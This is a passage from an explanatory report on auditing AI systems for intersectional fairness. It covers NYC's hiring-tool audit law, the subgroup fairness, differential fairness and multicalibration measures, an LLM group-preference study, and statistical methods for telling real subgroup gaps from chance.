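But confidence also fell when the added word was "White" or "cisgender". Arif Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly memorised familiar sentences and did worse on unfamiliar ones. Some of the lost confidence therefore comes from the unfamiliar wording and would affect any subgroup. The measure also tends to give larger gaps when there are more subgroups, because the highest and lowest of eight will usually be further apart than the highest and lowest of four, even if the subgroups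 differ only by chance.

Much testing still covers only one attribute. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) examined calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. It found that most of the models it tested were worse calibrated for female pronouns than for male ones. Because it tested only gender, it could not show whether the problem was greater for some women than for others.

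### Whom a model would rather help

In *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies*, Sainath (2026) asked models to choose which of two groups of people should receive the same improvement, for example in healthcare or housing. The 15 groups were people in general, men, women, four racial groups and the eight combinations of race and gender. Sainath compared every pair in eight policy areas with several wordings, and presented each pair in both orders because models tend to favour an option for its position. Each of three small models, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, received 25,200 prompts.

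Sainath converted the choices into a score for each group, with "people in general" fixed at 0. The formula gives the probability that a model picks group *i* over group *j* as

Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √2),

where μ is a group's score and Φ turns the difference into a probability using the bell curve. Among the eight combinations, Black women scored highest and white men lowest in all three models. Qwen's scores were +0.63 and −3.48, which means that it would choose to help Black women over white men more than 99% of the time. For Llama the figure is about 93%.

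Adding the separate scores for gender and race overstated the gap between white men and Black women by 26% to 40% across the three models. In Qwen, men scored −2.53 and white people −2.70, which predicts −5.23 for white men. Women scored −0.34 and Black people +0.28, which predicts −0.06 for Black women. The predicted gap is therefore 5.17, but the actual gap was 4.11, so the sum overstated it by 26%. In *Gender Shades*, the sum understated the disadvantage, so an auditor can't assume that single-attribute results will overstate disparities.

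The models already showed a much weaker form of the ranking before they were trained as assistants. That training widened the spread of scores by a factor of 3.6 to 7.3. The ranking largely held when Sainath replaced the group names with descriptions that did not name a race, such as males who hold the most corporate leadership positions.

It is less clear what the scores measure. Sainath interprets them as the value a model places on each group, but a person asked who should get better healthcare might choose the group they think needs it more without valuing anyone's life less. Sainath acknowledges that the prompts may encourage models to compensate for disadvantage, and that the method can't distinguish real values from patterns imitated from text. All three models are small by current standards, and nobody has shown that the ranking predicts how a model handles an actual job application.

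All these tests measure how models treat people in a subgroup, not how well the models reflect those people's values. Qwen would give Black women first priority for better housing, but that result is not evidence that it can accurately describe what Black women want from housing policy or that its own answers resemble theirs.

### New York City puts the combinations into law

New York City has required intersectional audits of some hiring software since 2023. Its Local Law 144 covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results.

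Section 5-301 of *The Rules of the City of New York* requires the auditor to calculate each category's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share who score above the median. A category's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest category's rate. Auditors must report these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. Many readers compare the ratios with the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, but the city sets no minimum.

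The rules include an invented example of a tool that screens résumés:

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 0.98 |
| Black applicants (lowest ratio by race) | 390 | 170 | 0.84 |
| Native American women (lowest combination) | 17 | 7 | 0.79 |

Every ratio for sex alone or race alone is above 0.8, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.79. If the tool had selected one more of them, it would have been 0.90. The auditor could also leave the ratio out, because the rules allow this for any category with less than 2% of the people in the data. The 17 Native American women are 0.7% of the 2,571 applicants in the example. The summary must still give the category's size and selection rate and explain the omission.

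The exclusion affects combinations of attributes more than single ones. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2024) compares the 2% threshold with census figures for the city. Women of two or more races were 1.83% of the population and men 1.57%, so the group exceeds the threshold as a whole but not when divided by sex. Six of the 14 combinations in the city's rules fall below 2% in the census figures, although a given employer's applicants may differ from the city's population. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm sells software for these audits, want the city to abolish the exclusion. They also object that equal selection rates do not show whether a tool judges people's qualifications accurately.

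The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, states that the city's audit law requires no specific action in response to an audit, even if the results are poor, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. The city keeps no central list, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

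In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from the results by race or by combinations of race and sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate, and the rest showed no clear pattern in which group had the low ratio. The 2% exclusion often removed the ratios for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants.

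Missing information was a larger problem than small categories. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Suppose a tool selected 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and another 100 applicants did not state their group. If those 100 all belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all, the group's selection rate would be 50 out of 200, or 25%. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 75%. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for each published ratio with enough data and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing people resembled the applicants whose details were known, the share would be 28%.

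Some audits contained little evidence about real applicants. The law allows invented test data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. One audit drew its applicants' scores from a random number generator, which would make any tool look fair. Auditors may also pool records from several employers. Each employer chooses its own cut-off score, so a published ratio may not describe hiring at the company that published it.

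Employers also have broad discretion over whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit does not prove that a company has broken the law. At the time of writing, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the city had enforced it.

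## Can a system treat every group equally and still fail their combinations?

The invented employer with 700 applicants treated every group defined by a single attribute equally, yet hired no Black women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) named this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

Their example is as extreme as possible. Suppose 400 people apply for a loan: 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women. A program accepts all the Black men and all the white women, and rejects everyone else. Its acceptance rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, so it satisfies statistical parity, which means equal rates of an outcome across groups, for each attribute separately. But its acceptance rate is 100% for two of the combinations and 0% for the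 other two.

A developer can produce such a program by accident. A training algorithm instructed only to equalise the rates for men, women, Black people and white people can do so while giving Black women a very different rate.

### Size times gap

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) gives the typical definition of a fair system as one whose performance on each group differs little from its performance on everyone. Kearns and colleagues apply this comparison to a large family of overlapping groups, and multiply each difference by the size of the group. Under their definition, called subgroup fairness, every group *g* in the family must satisfy

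α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ.

Here α(g) is the group's share of the population, and β(g) is the absolute difference between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. The auditor chooses the tolerance γ. In the example with 400 applicants, each combination is a quarter of the population and its acceptance rate is 50 percentage points from the overall rate, so the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

A second version of the definition compares false positive rates instead of acceptance rates. The false positive rate is how often the system accepts someone it should reject. In this version, α(g) counts only the group members the system should reject.

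The gap is multiplied by group size because a gap measured on a handful of people may be due to chance and shouldn't decide the result. But this leaves very small groups with no protection. A gap can't be larger than 1, so with a tolerance of 0.01 the system can treat any group under 1% of the population in any way and still meet the tolerance.

A system can also reject every member of a somewhat larger group and still pass. If it accepts 20% of all applicants, a group with no acceptances has a gap of 0.2. This gap is multiplied by the group's share of applicants, so at a tolerance of 0.01 the system passes if the group is no more than 5% of applicants. The invented employer hired 20% of all applicants but no Black women, who were 2.9% of applicants. The weighted gap is about 0.006, so the employer passes at a tolerance of 0.01 but fails at 0.005.

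### Why an auditor can't demand fairness for every possible group

No imperfect system could satisfy a stricter auditor who wanted fairness for every group that anyone could define. A program that is right about 90% of people is wrong about the other 10%, and those people form a group with an error rate of 100%. Nobody could have identified that group without first seeing the program's mistakes, so the same complaint would apply to any system that makes mistakes.

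Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) encountered the same difficulty independently in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They imagine an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then finds a set of people who did better than a program had predicted, either because the program overlooked something about them or because they were lucky. They propose holding the program responsible for every group that someone could have identified efficiently from the data, and for no others.

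Both teams therefore use rules to define a family of groups in advance. One kind of rule combines attributes with "and", such as "Black and female and over 50". Another weights each of a person's attributes, adds them up, and includes everyone whose total is above a cut-off. Kearns and colleagues build their rules only from protected attributes such as race and sex, while Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow rules based on any information in the data.

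The rules must not be too flexible, or they could pick out the misclassified people. Learning theorists measure flexibility by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of people that the rules can divide up in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, a large enough sample gives a good estimate of every group's size times its gap at once. The sample doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of groups. Twenty yes-or-no attributes can define more than a million groups, about a thousand times as many as ten attributes, but Kearns and colleagues need only about twice as much data.

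A sample this small is enough only because each group's gap is multiplied by the group's share of the population. In a group of three people, the measured gap may be badly wrong, but multiplying it by a tiny share makes the error tiny too. The same sample would be too small to estimate the unweighted gap in each of a million groups.

### Why the worst group is hard to find

An auditor who follows New York City's hiring rules can calculate a result for each of the 14 combinations of race and sex. An auditor with a million groups to check needs a faster way to find the one with the largest violation. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as a well-known problem in machine learning.

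Suppose a program accepts half of all applicants but accepts 80% of one group that makes up 20% of the applicants. The group's share of applicants times its gap from the overall acceptance rate is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Someone who knows only whether each applicant belongs to the group can predict the program's decisions better than by tossing a coin. Among 100 applicants, guessing "accepted" for the 20 members is right 16 times and guessing "rejected" for the other 80 is right 46 times, for a total of 62 correct guesses, compared with an average of 50 from coin tosses.

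Conversely, any rule that predicts the program's decisions better than a coin toss picks out a group with an unusual acceptance rate. Looking for an unfairly treated group therefore amounts to looking for a rule that predicts the decisions from people's protected attributes.

Theorists call this task weak agnostic learning. The learner must find a rule that predicts better than random guessing whenever the family contains a good enough one, without assuming that any rule fits the data perfectly. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can do this quickly in every case, even when the rules only join attributes with "and".

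Ordinary methods such as regression often work well on real data, so auditors can still search for groups that are treated unfairly. They can check any group they find by calculating its rate directly. If they find none, their method may have missed one.

### A game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues also devised a way to train a system that meets their definition. They set it up as a game between two algorithms, the Learner and the Auditor. The Learner chooses a classifier (a program that sorts cases into yes and no) to keep mistakes low. The Auditor searches for the group with the largest violation.

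The Learner begins with the most accurate classifier it can find, ignoring fairness. The Auditor looks for the group whose size multiplied by its gap is largest. If that product is above the tolerance, the Auditor adds a penalty for treating that group unequally. In the next round, the Learner looks for a classifier that keeps both its mistakes and the accumulated penalties as low as possible. The Auditor then examines the average behaviour of all the classifiers so far and searches again.

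Correcting one group's rate can disturb another's, so the Auditor may penalise the same group several times. Play ends when neither side can improve its position by much. At that point, no group in the family is far above the tolerance, and no other system that meets the tolerance would make far fewer mistakes.

For each new case, the finished system randomly picks one of the classifiers from all the rounds, so two identical applicants can receive different decisions.

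The researchers proved that one version of the game takes a manageable number of rounds if both players can solve their search problems perfectly, which real algorithms can't guarantee. Their experiments used a simpler version, which has no such limit on the number of rounds, and linear regression for both searches.

### What happened on real data

The first experiment used public data from the 1990s on 1,994 US communities to predict, from 122 features, which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. The researchers treated 18 of the features as protected, including residents' race, their incomes by race and the racial make-up of the police. The groups were sets of communities rather than people, and a false positive was a lower-crime community that the classifier labelled high-crime.

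A classifier that always answers "lower crime" is wrong 30% of the time. Kearns and colleagues found a range of better classifiers. At one end, the classifier was wrong about 12% of the time and had a largest fairness violation of 0.025. At the other, it was wrong about 21% of the time and had no violation. Complete fairness on this measure therefore gave up half of the improvement over always giving the same answer, but there were many compromises in between.

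This effort would be unnecessary if treating single-attribute groups equally usually meant that their combinations were treated equally too. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues tested whether it does on four data sets: the communities data again, and records of 2,053 law students, 396 school students and 2,021 adults from a census. They trained some classifiers to equalise false positive rates only across single-attribute groups and others to satisfy subgroup fairness, then searched both sets of classifiers for subgroups that were treated unfairly.

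On three of the four data sets, the classifiers trained on single attributes did much worse for subgroups. On the fourth, the law school data, equalising the single-attribute groups also fixed most of the subgroups. Having few protected attributes can't fully explain this exception, because the law school data had four and the census data had only three.

The size of the problem varied between the datasets. On the communities data, subgroup training reduced the largest violation from 0.026 to under 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a group with a 10% share, the gap fell from 26 points to less than 5. On the school data, the best single-attribute classifier left a violation of 0.002, and subgroup training left none. For a group with a 10% share, or about 40 students, 0.002 is a 2-point gap, or less than one student.

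Because the Auditor relied on regression, it might have missed groups with larger violations. Kearns and colleagues checked this on the communities data by protecting only two features, the percentages of white and Black residents, and calculating the violation directly for 400 groups. At the start, 61% of the groups had a violation above 0.02, and mostly white communities had the higher false positive rate. This pattern had reversed by round 7 and switched back by round 13. The swings then shrank, and by round 1,301 no group had a violation above 0.0028.

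The method didn't always settle. On the census data, its results were still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds. The researchers also measured fairness on the data they used to train the classifiers, so the figures don't show how evenly the classifiers would treat new cases.

### One loan program, several measures

Other measures give small groups more weight, and they can be compared using one invented example. A bank tests a loan program on 2,000 past borrowers, so it already knows who repaid. The program estimates each borrower's chance of repaying as either 80% or 40%, and it would approve those with 80%.

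| Borrowers | Number | Would approve | Repaid, of those approved | Repaid, of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 480 of 600 (80%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| White women | 800 | 480 (60%) | 384 of 480 (80%) | 128 of 320 (40%) |
| Black men | 175 | 105 (60%) | 84 of 105 (80%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
| Black women | 25 | 5 (20%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

The approval rate is 59% for women and 55% for Black borrowers, compared with 60% for men and for white borrowers, so checks of one attribute at a time would find little wrong. Subgroup fairness would not catch the problem either, because it weights each group's gap by the group's share of borrowers. Black women are 1.25% of the borrowers and their approval rate is 39.5 points below the overall rate, so their weighted gap is 0.0125 × 0.395 = 0.005, half of a 0.01 tolerance. The program would still pass if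 it refused all 25 Black women.

In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) object that the size term discounts the minorities that intersectionality is concerned with. They accept that a utilitarian could defend the term, because a small gap in a large group may affect more people than a large gap in a small one. Their own measure, differential fairness, leaves out group size.

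### Ratios between subgroups

Differential fairness compares every pair of intersectional subgroups on every possible outcome. For subgroups *i* and *j* and outcome *y*, it requires

e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | i) / P(y | j) ≤ e^ε.

The smaller ε is, the closer the subgroups' rates have to be, and ε = 0 means they are equal. The four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of about 0.22, but it applies only to the favourable outcome.

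In the bank's data, the highest approval rate is three times the lowest (60% against 20%), and the highest refusal rate is twice the lowest (80% against 40%). ε is the natural logarithm of the larger ratio, so it equals ln 3, or 1.10. ε would be the same if there were 25,000 Black women instead of 25.

Because of this property, *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes differential fairness as covering all groups regardless of their size. In practice, someone still has to estimate the rates. If the program refused all 25 Black women, the ratio would be zero and no finite ε would be large enough. Foulds and colleagues handle such cases by adding a small constant to every count. Adding 1 gives an ε of 2.8 for the bank, and adding 0.1 gives 5.0, so the result for a very small group with no approvals depends heavily on the constant. The researchers say their measure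 needs a reasonable amount of data for each subgroup, and they intend it for about 4 to 32 subgroups.

If the measure holds for every combination of race and gender, it also holds for race and gender separately. The approval rate for women, for example, is a weighted average of the rates for white women and Black women, so it must lie between them. Size-weighted results don't guarantee this. On COMPAS, a data set about predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Foulds and colleagues found a violation of 0.066 for gender alone but 0.060 for race and gender combined, because dividing people into smaller groups reduced the weights. An auditor using subgroup fairness can avoid this problem by also checking the single-attribute groups.

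Foulds and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict income while keeping ε low across combinations of race, gender and nationality. The largest ratio between subgroups fell from 5.2 to 1.5 when calculated from the network's predicted probabilities, and accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.1%. The largest ratio fell only from 8.3 to 5.0 when calculated from the network's final yes-or-no answers. These last figures are more relevant to the people affected, because they usually experience the final decision rather than the probability behind it.

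The choice of ε needs care as well. Andrews, Shah and Cheng (2023), in *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records*, applied subgroup fairness and differential fairness to words in doctors' notes that can cast doubt on what a patient reports, such as "claims" and "insists". They compared eight combinations of race and gender, ranging from 512 Asian women to 20,317 white men, and set ε at 0.01. That allows rates to differ by only about 1%, or half a percentage point if the rate is 50%, but in a group of 512 people, chance alone commonly moves a rate by two percentage points.

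### Comparing the best and worst subgroups

*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) proposed a simpler method. An auditor calculates any fairness measure for every subgroup and divides the lowest value by the highest. A ratio of 1 means the measure is equal across subgroups. For the bank's approvals, the ratio is 20% divided by 60%, or 0.33. New York City's auditors do the same calculation when they report the lowest impact ratio among their combinations. A related measure, worst-group error, is the largest error in any group examined, such as the error rate for darker-skinned women in the *Gender Shades* audit.

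Ghosh and colleagues tried the method on a program that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. They calculated how often the program had predicted failure for people who had passed. The rate was 0.6% for women and 1.7% for men, so women appeared to do better. But it was 3.9% for Black women, higher than the 1.5% for white men. The highest rate was 6.5%, for Black men, and the lowest was 0.24%, for Asian women. Dividing the lowest by the highest gives 0.036, which the researchers describe as far from the ideal value of 1.

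The same results look much better when measured by correct predictions. Among those who passed, the program was right about 93.5% of Black men and 99.8% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.94. Ratios of rare events can be very small even when the difference in percentage points is modest, so an auditor who reports a ratio should also report the rates. Differential fairness removes the choice between counting errors and counting correct predictions by checking every outcome and keeping the most extreme ratio.

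A worst-case comparison gives a very small subgroup as much influence as a large one, and often more. If the bank's program approved one more Black woman, the ratio would rise from 0.33 to 0.40, while one more approval for a white man would barely change it. The smallest subgroups are also the most likely to have extreme rates by chance. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adding statistical significance tests.

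### Accurate probabilities for every group

Multicalibration, introduced by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, measures whether a program's predicted probabilities are right for each group, rather than whether approval rates are equal. A program is calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the people it gives a 40% chance of repaying do repay. A program can be calibrated for a large group and still be unfair to some of its members. If half of the group is certain to repay and the other half certain not to, a program that gives everyone a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole, yet it treats the reliable half no better than the rest.

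Multicalibration therefore requires calibration within every group in a large collection of overlapping groups. For each group *S* and each predicted probability *v*, the true rate of the outcome among members of *S* who received *v* must be within a tolerance α of *v*. The definition allows exceptions for up to a fraction α of each group's members.

The bank's program is well calibrated overall, since 41% of the borrowers it gave a 40% chance of repaying did repay. The rate was 42% for women and 49% for Black borrowers, both within a tolerance of 10 points. But 80% of the Black women with that score repaid, so the program underestimated their repayment rate by 40 points.

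A developer can repair this by repeatedly patching the predictions, as *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes. An algorithm finds the combination of group and score with the largest error, weighted by its number of cases, and shifts those predictions to match the true rate. It then searches again, because the groups overlap and one correction can disturb another. Each correction makes the predictions more accurate overall, so the process has to end.

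Multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly, for the same reason. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated program can predict almost as well as the best program in any chosen set. Equalising rates does not guarantee this, as the rise in errors on the communities data showed. However, finding the group that needs a correction is, in the worst case, as hard as the Auditor's search in the game.

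For the bank, one patch raises the score of 20 Black women from 40% to 80%. The program is then calibrated for every group in the table, and it would approve all 25 Black women, compared with 60% of everyone else. The worst-case ratio is now 0.6, which still fails the four-fifths rule, this time in Black women's favour. If only 8 of the 20 refused Black women (40%) had repaid, the original program would have been multicalibrated while approving just 20% of Black women.

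The measures disagree because they are based on different assumptions about what a fair system should do when outcomes really do differ between groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts genetic disease. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and lowering their predicted risk to match everyone else's would help nobody. Foulds and colleagues are more concerned with cases such as college admissions, where poverty and racism may have lowered a student's grades and an accurate prediction would pass that unfairness on. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues agree that their measure, multicalibration, does not correct for past discrimination, and that preferential treatment may sometimes be right. Multicalibration also needs a known outcome to compare the predictions with, and questions about values have no such outcome.

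In its original form, multicalibration protects only groups above a minimum size. If the bank set the minimum at 1% of borrowers, the guarantee would cover Black women, but a 2% minimum would exclude them. All groups above the minimum have the same tolerance, regardless of size. Halving the minimum size multiplies the number of cases needed by about 2.8, according to the researchers' formula.

Detommaso and colleagues use a later definition that again weights errors by group size. They wanted language models to give reliable probabilities that their answers are correct. A model's confidence can be right on average but too high for academic citations and too low for state capitals, so they grouped questions by topic and other features. Their definition averages the squared error within each group and allows a larger average in smaller groups. The limit is the tolerance divided by the group's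 share of the data. In the bank's original results, the average squared error for Black women is 0.128. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a share of 1.25%, the limit is 0.8, and the program passes.

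## How can an auditor tell a real subgroup gap from chance?

Every subgroup comparison uses rates from a limited number of people. If a bank tests its loan program on 25 Black women, the rate it measures could be quite different from the rate for all the Black women who might apply. An auditor who checks many small subgroups will probably find at least one that looks bad by chance.

### A 30-point gap from an even-handed model

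Suppose an auditor asks 30 people in each of 30 subgroups whether they agree with a model's answer to a question. Suppose also that exactly 80% of all the people in each subgroup would agree, so the model suits every subgroup equally well.

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. Its formula is √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the true rate and *n* is the number of people. For 30 people and a true rate of 80%, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points. If an auditor divides 900 people into 450 men and 450 women, it is 1.9 points for each group at the same rate. Halving the standard error requires four times as many people.

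Most of the subgroups will therefore have agreement rates between 73% and 87%. But the lowest of the 30 rates will typically be about 65% (19 or 20 people out of 30) and the highest about 93%, a gap of nearly 30 points even though the model suits everyone equally. The average gap between men and women would be only 2 points, so an auditor who compared the two gaps might wrongly conclude that the model has a serious intersectional problem.

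Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the common ways of summarising gaps between groups all exaggerate them like this. For the variance, a measure of how spread out the groups' rates are, they worked out the size of the error:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

In the example, the true variance is zero, but the measured variance averages 0.0053, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.3 percentage points. An auditor can correct for this by subtracting the expected sampling variance from the measured variance.

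Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true rate of 80%, so the true variance between groups was zero. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for that variance, a range that should contain the true value in 95% of audits. Over 1,000 simulations, the uncorrected intervals never contained zero. The researchers had built the intervals by repeatedly resampling the data, which adds noise to the noise that already comes from sampling small groups. After they corrected for both, the intervals contained zero 99.7% of the time. On real census data, the uncorrected method indicated that a program identified high earners better in some racial and age groups than in others. After correction, those differences could have been due to chance.

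Picking the worst subgroup also exaggerates how badly that subgroup fares. Medical researchers call this the winner's curse, and *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes it for patients who seem to respond unusually to a drug. An auditor can avoid it by searching for the worst subgroup in half of the data and measuring that subgroup's rate in the other half, but the results are noisier because each step uses less data.

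### Why small groups still matter

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues) argues that small groups present a moral problem as well as a statistical one. Disadvantaged groups tend to be underrepresented in data, so auditors often have the least data on the people they most need to protect. A rate calculated from very few people means little. In a group of one, for example, a program's accuracy can only be 0% or 100%. The paper estimates that a European audit covering ethnicity, nationality, gender and three yes-or-no attributes would have 2,592 subgroups, even without age.

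One proposal has three minimum requirements for a fairness measure. One of these, called minimal justice, is that the standard must not be lower for some groups, such as those with a history of discrimination. Subgroup fairness can fail this requirement because it weights gaps by group size, which allows larger gaps in smaller groups.

Consistent conceptualization means applying one idea of fairness without exception. The ratios that Foulds and colleagues use meet this standard because they require equality between every pair of subgroups. A measure by Molina and Loiseau does not, because it allows a small number of people to face severe discrimination.

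A fairness metric is incentive compatible if developers can't improve their score by collecting less data or making predictions they know are wrong. Statistical parity fails this test because it can reward knowingly wrong predictions. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a bank that knew exactly who would repay would still have to reject some people who would repay, or approve some who wouldn't, to approve both groups at the same rate.

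Subgroup fairness weights each group's accuracy gap by the group's share of the data, so collecting more records from a small group can make a program fail the test. Suppose a program is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of a group that makes up 1% of the data. The weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, which passes at a tolerance of 0.01. If the developer collects more records from the group and its share rises to 2%, the weighted gap becomes 0.014 and the same program fails. Himmelreich and colleagues saw this pattern when they added records from small subgroups in four data sets, although it was less consistent in two of them. An auditor could remove the incentive to avoid collecting these records by taking each group's share from a census instead of the test data.

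### Enough for everyone, or the same for everyone?

Most fairness measures test for equality, so a program can pass by serving everyone equally badly. Himmelreich and colleagues ask whether every group gets enough, a standard philosophers call sufficiency. If "enough" means 80% accuracy, a program passes when it is right about 99% of white men and 81% of Black women. That may be acceptable for a tool that translates letters, but when people compete for jobs, the gap itself puts Black women at a disadvantage.

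The researchers designed two tests of sufficiency. The optimist's test presumes that the program is good enough until the data show otherwise, and the pessimist's test presumes that it isn't. Both use the interval

m ± 1.64 √(m(1 − m)/n),

where *m* is the accuracy measured in a group of *n* people. The optimist takes the upper end of each group's interval, the pessimist takes the lower end, and the lowest value across all groups is the program's score.

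In the example with 900 people, suppose 20 of the 30 people in the worst subgroup agree with the model. The optimist's score is then 81% and the pessimist's is 53%. The data are consistent with 81% agreement in every subgroup, but they establish only 53%.

The optimist's test can be lenient towards small groups too. A group of 10 people with a measured accuracy of 60% has an upper limit of 85%, so it would pass a standard of 80%. This leniency depends on how many people the auditor tested, whereas in subgroup fairness it depends on the group's share of the population. More data would reduce it, which could give a developer a reason not to collect more.

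Himmelreich and colleagues looked for that incentive in 18 data sets that fairness researchers commonly use. In each, they found the group that determined the score, then retrained the program with 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% of that group's records. Both scores tended to rise as they added records, evidently because more data improved the programs enough to outweigh the stricter test. But the result applies only when developers retrain, because extra test data would tighten the optimist's limit without improving the program. The researchers also measured accuracy partly on records used for training.

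The two tests can base their scores on very different groups. On census data, the optimist's score came from 4,256 white men in their fifties, and the pessimist's came from 10 men in their sixties in the "other" racial category. In another data set, the pessimist's score came from a single Hawaiian girl and was −11%, which is impossible for an accuracy. The researchers present their tests as illustrations, and a practical audit would need a better interval for small groups.

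### Groups too small to test

The formula behind those intervals assumes a large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas for fewer than a few hundred data points. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses one only when the group and everyone outside it each have at least 30 acceptances and 30 refusals. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian method, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates, updates it with the data and reports the range that remains plausible.

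They compared their method with a common rule that flags any gap of more than 10 points. They randomly split criminal-justice records 20 times, training and testing a program on each split. For one small subgroup, the 10-point rule found unfairness in about half of the splits, while the new method consistently found too little evidence of it. In census data, the rule missed a smaller gap in a large subgroup, but the new method could distinguish that gap from chance.

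Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence of disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a program refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the test can detect a disadvantage. An auditor who finds no significant gap for a smaller group has learned nothing about whether the program is fair.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns these intervals into a score by counting only the part of a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. If a subgroup's gap is 30 points and the interval runs from 12 to 48, the gap counts as 12 points. If the interval includes zero, the gap counts as zero, so a small group with a real disadvantage adds nothing to the total when the estimate is too uncertain.

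### Correcting for many comparisons

An auditor who checks 30 subgroups has 30 opportunities to mistake chance variation for a real gap. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk to 5%, the auditor can accept a risk of only about 0.17% on each of the 30 tests.

The table applies this to the subgroups of 30 people, assuming the auditor tests each subgroup against a standard of 80% agreement. The last column gives the chance of detecting a subgroup whose true agreement is only 70%.

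| Method | Flags a subgroup if | Chance of any false flag when all are at 80% | Chance of detecting a subgroup at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 19 or fewer agree | 54% | 27% |
| Bonferroni | 16 or fewer agree | 3% | 4% |

The correction nearly eliminates false alarms, but the audit then misses almost every real 10-point shortfall. The auditor would need about 110 people in the subgroup to have an 80% chance of detecting one without the correction, and about 240 with it. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) recommend calculating the required sample size before collecting data in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*.

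The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the average share of flags that are false instead of the chance of making any false flag. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes the steps. For each subgroup, the auditor calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real gap. The auditor then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit, which rises along the list. With 30 subgroups and a 5% target, the limits are 0.17%, 0.33%, 0.50% and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value within its limit and flags that subgroup and all those before it.

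This procedure detects more real gaps when there are several of them, but some of its flags will probably be wrong. Overlapping groups, such as Black women and women over 50, complicate matters because the same people affect both results. Cherian and Candès (2023) proved in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* that their version still works for overlapping groups when the outcome is yes or no and the sample is large.

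### Measuring the noise floor

An auditor can measure how much chance contributes instead of calculating it. The noise floor is the gap between two samples of the same people. An auditor can estimate it by randomly splitting a group in half and comparing the halves, or by giving a model the same task twice.

Survey comparisons need a floor, the distance expected from chance alone, because distances between sets of answers can't be negative, so chance differences never cancel out. If a group is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, two random samples of 30 members will differ by about 10 percentage points on average. A model that differs from one such sample by 10 points may therefore match the group as well as a second sample would. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses split halves of the World Values Survey, an international poll, to estimate the best score a model could achieve.

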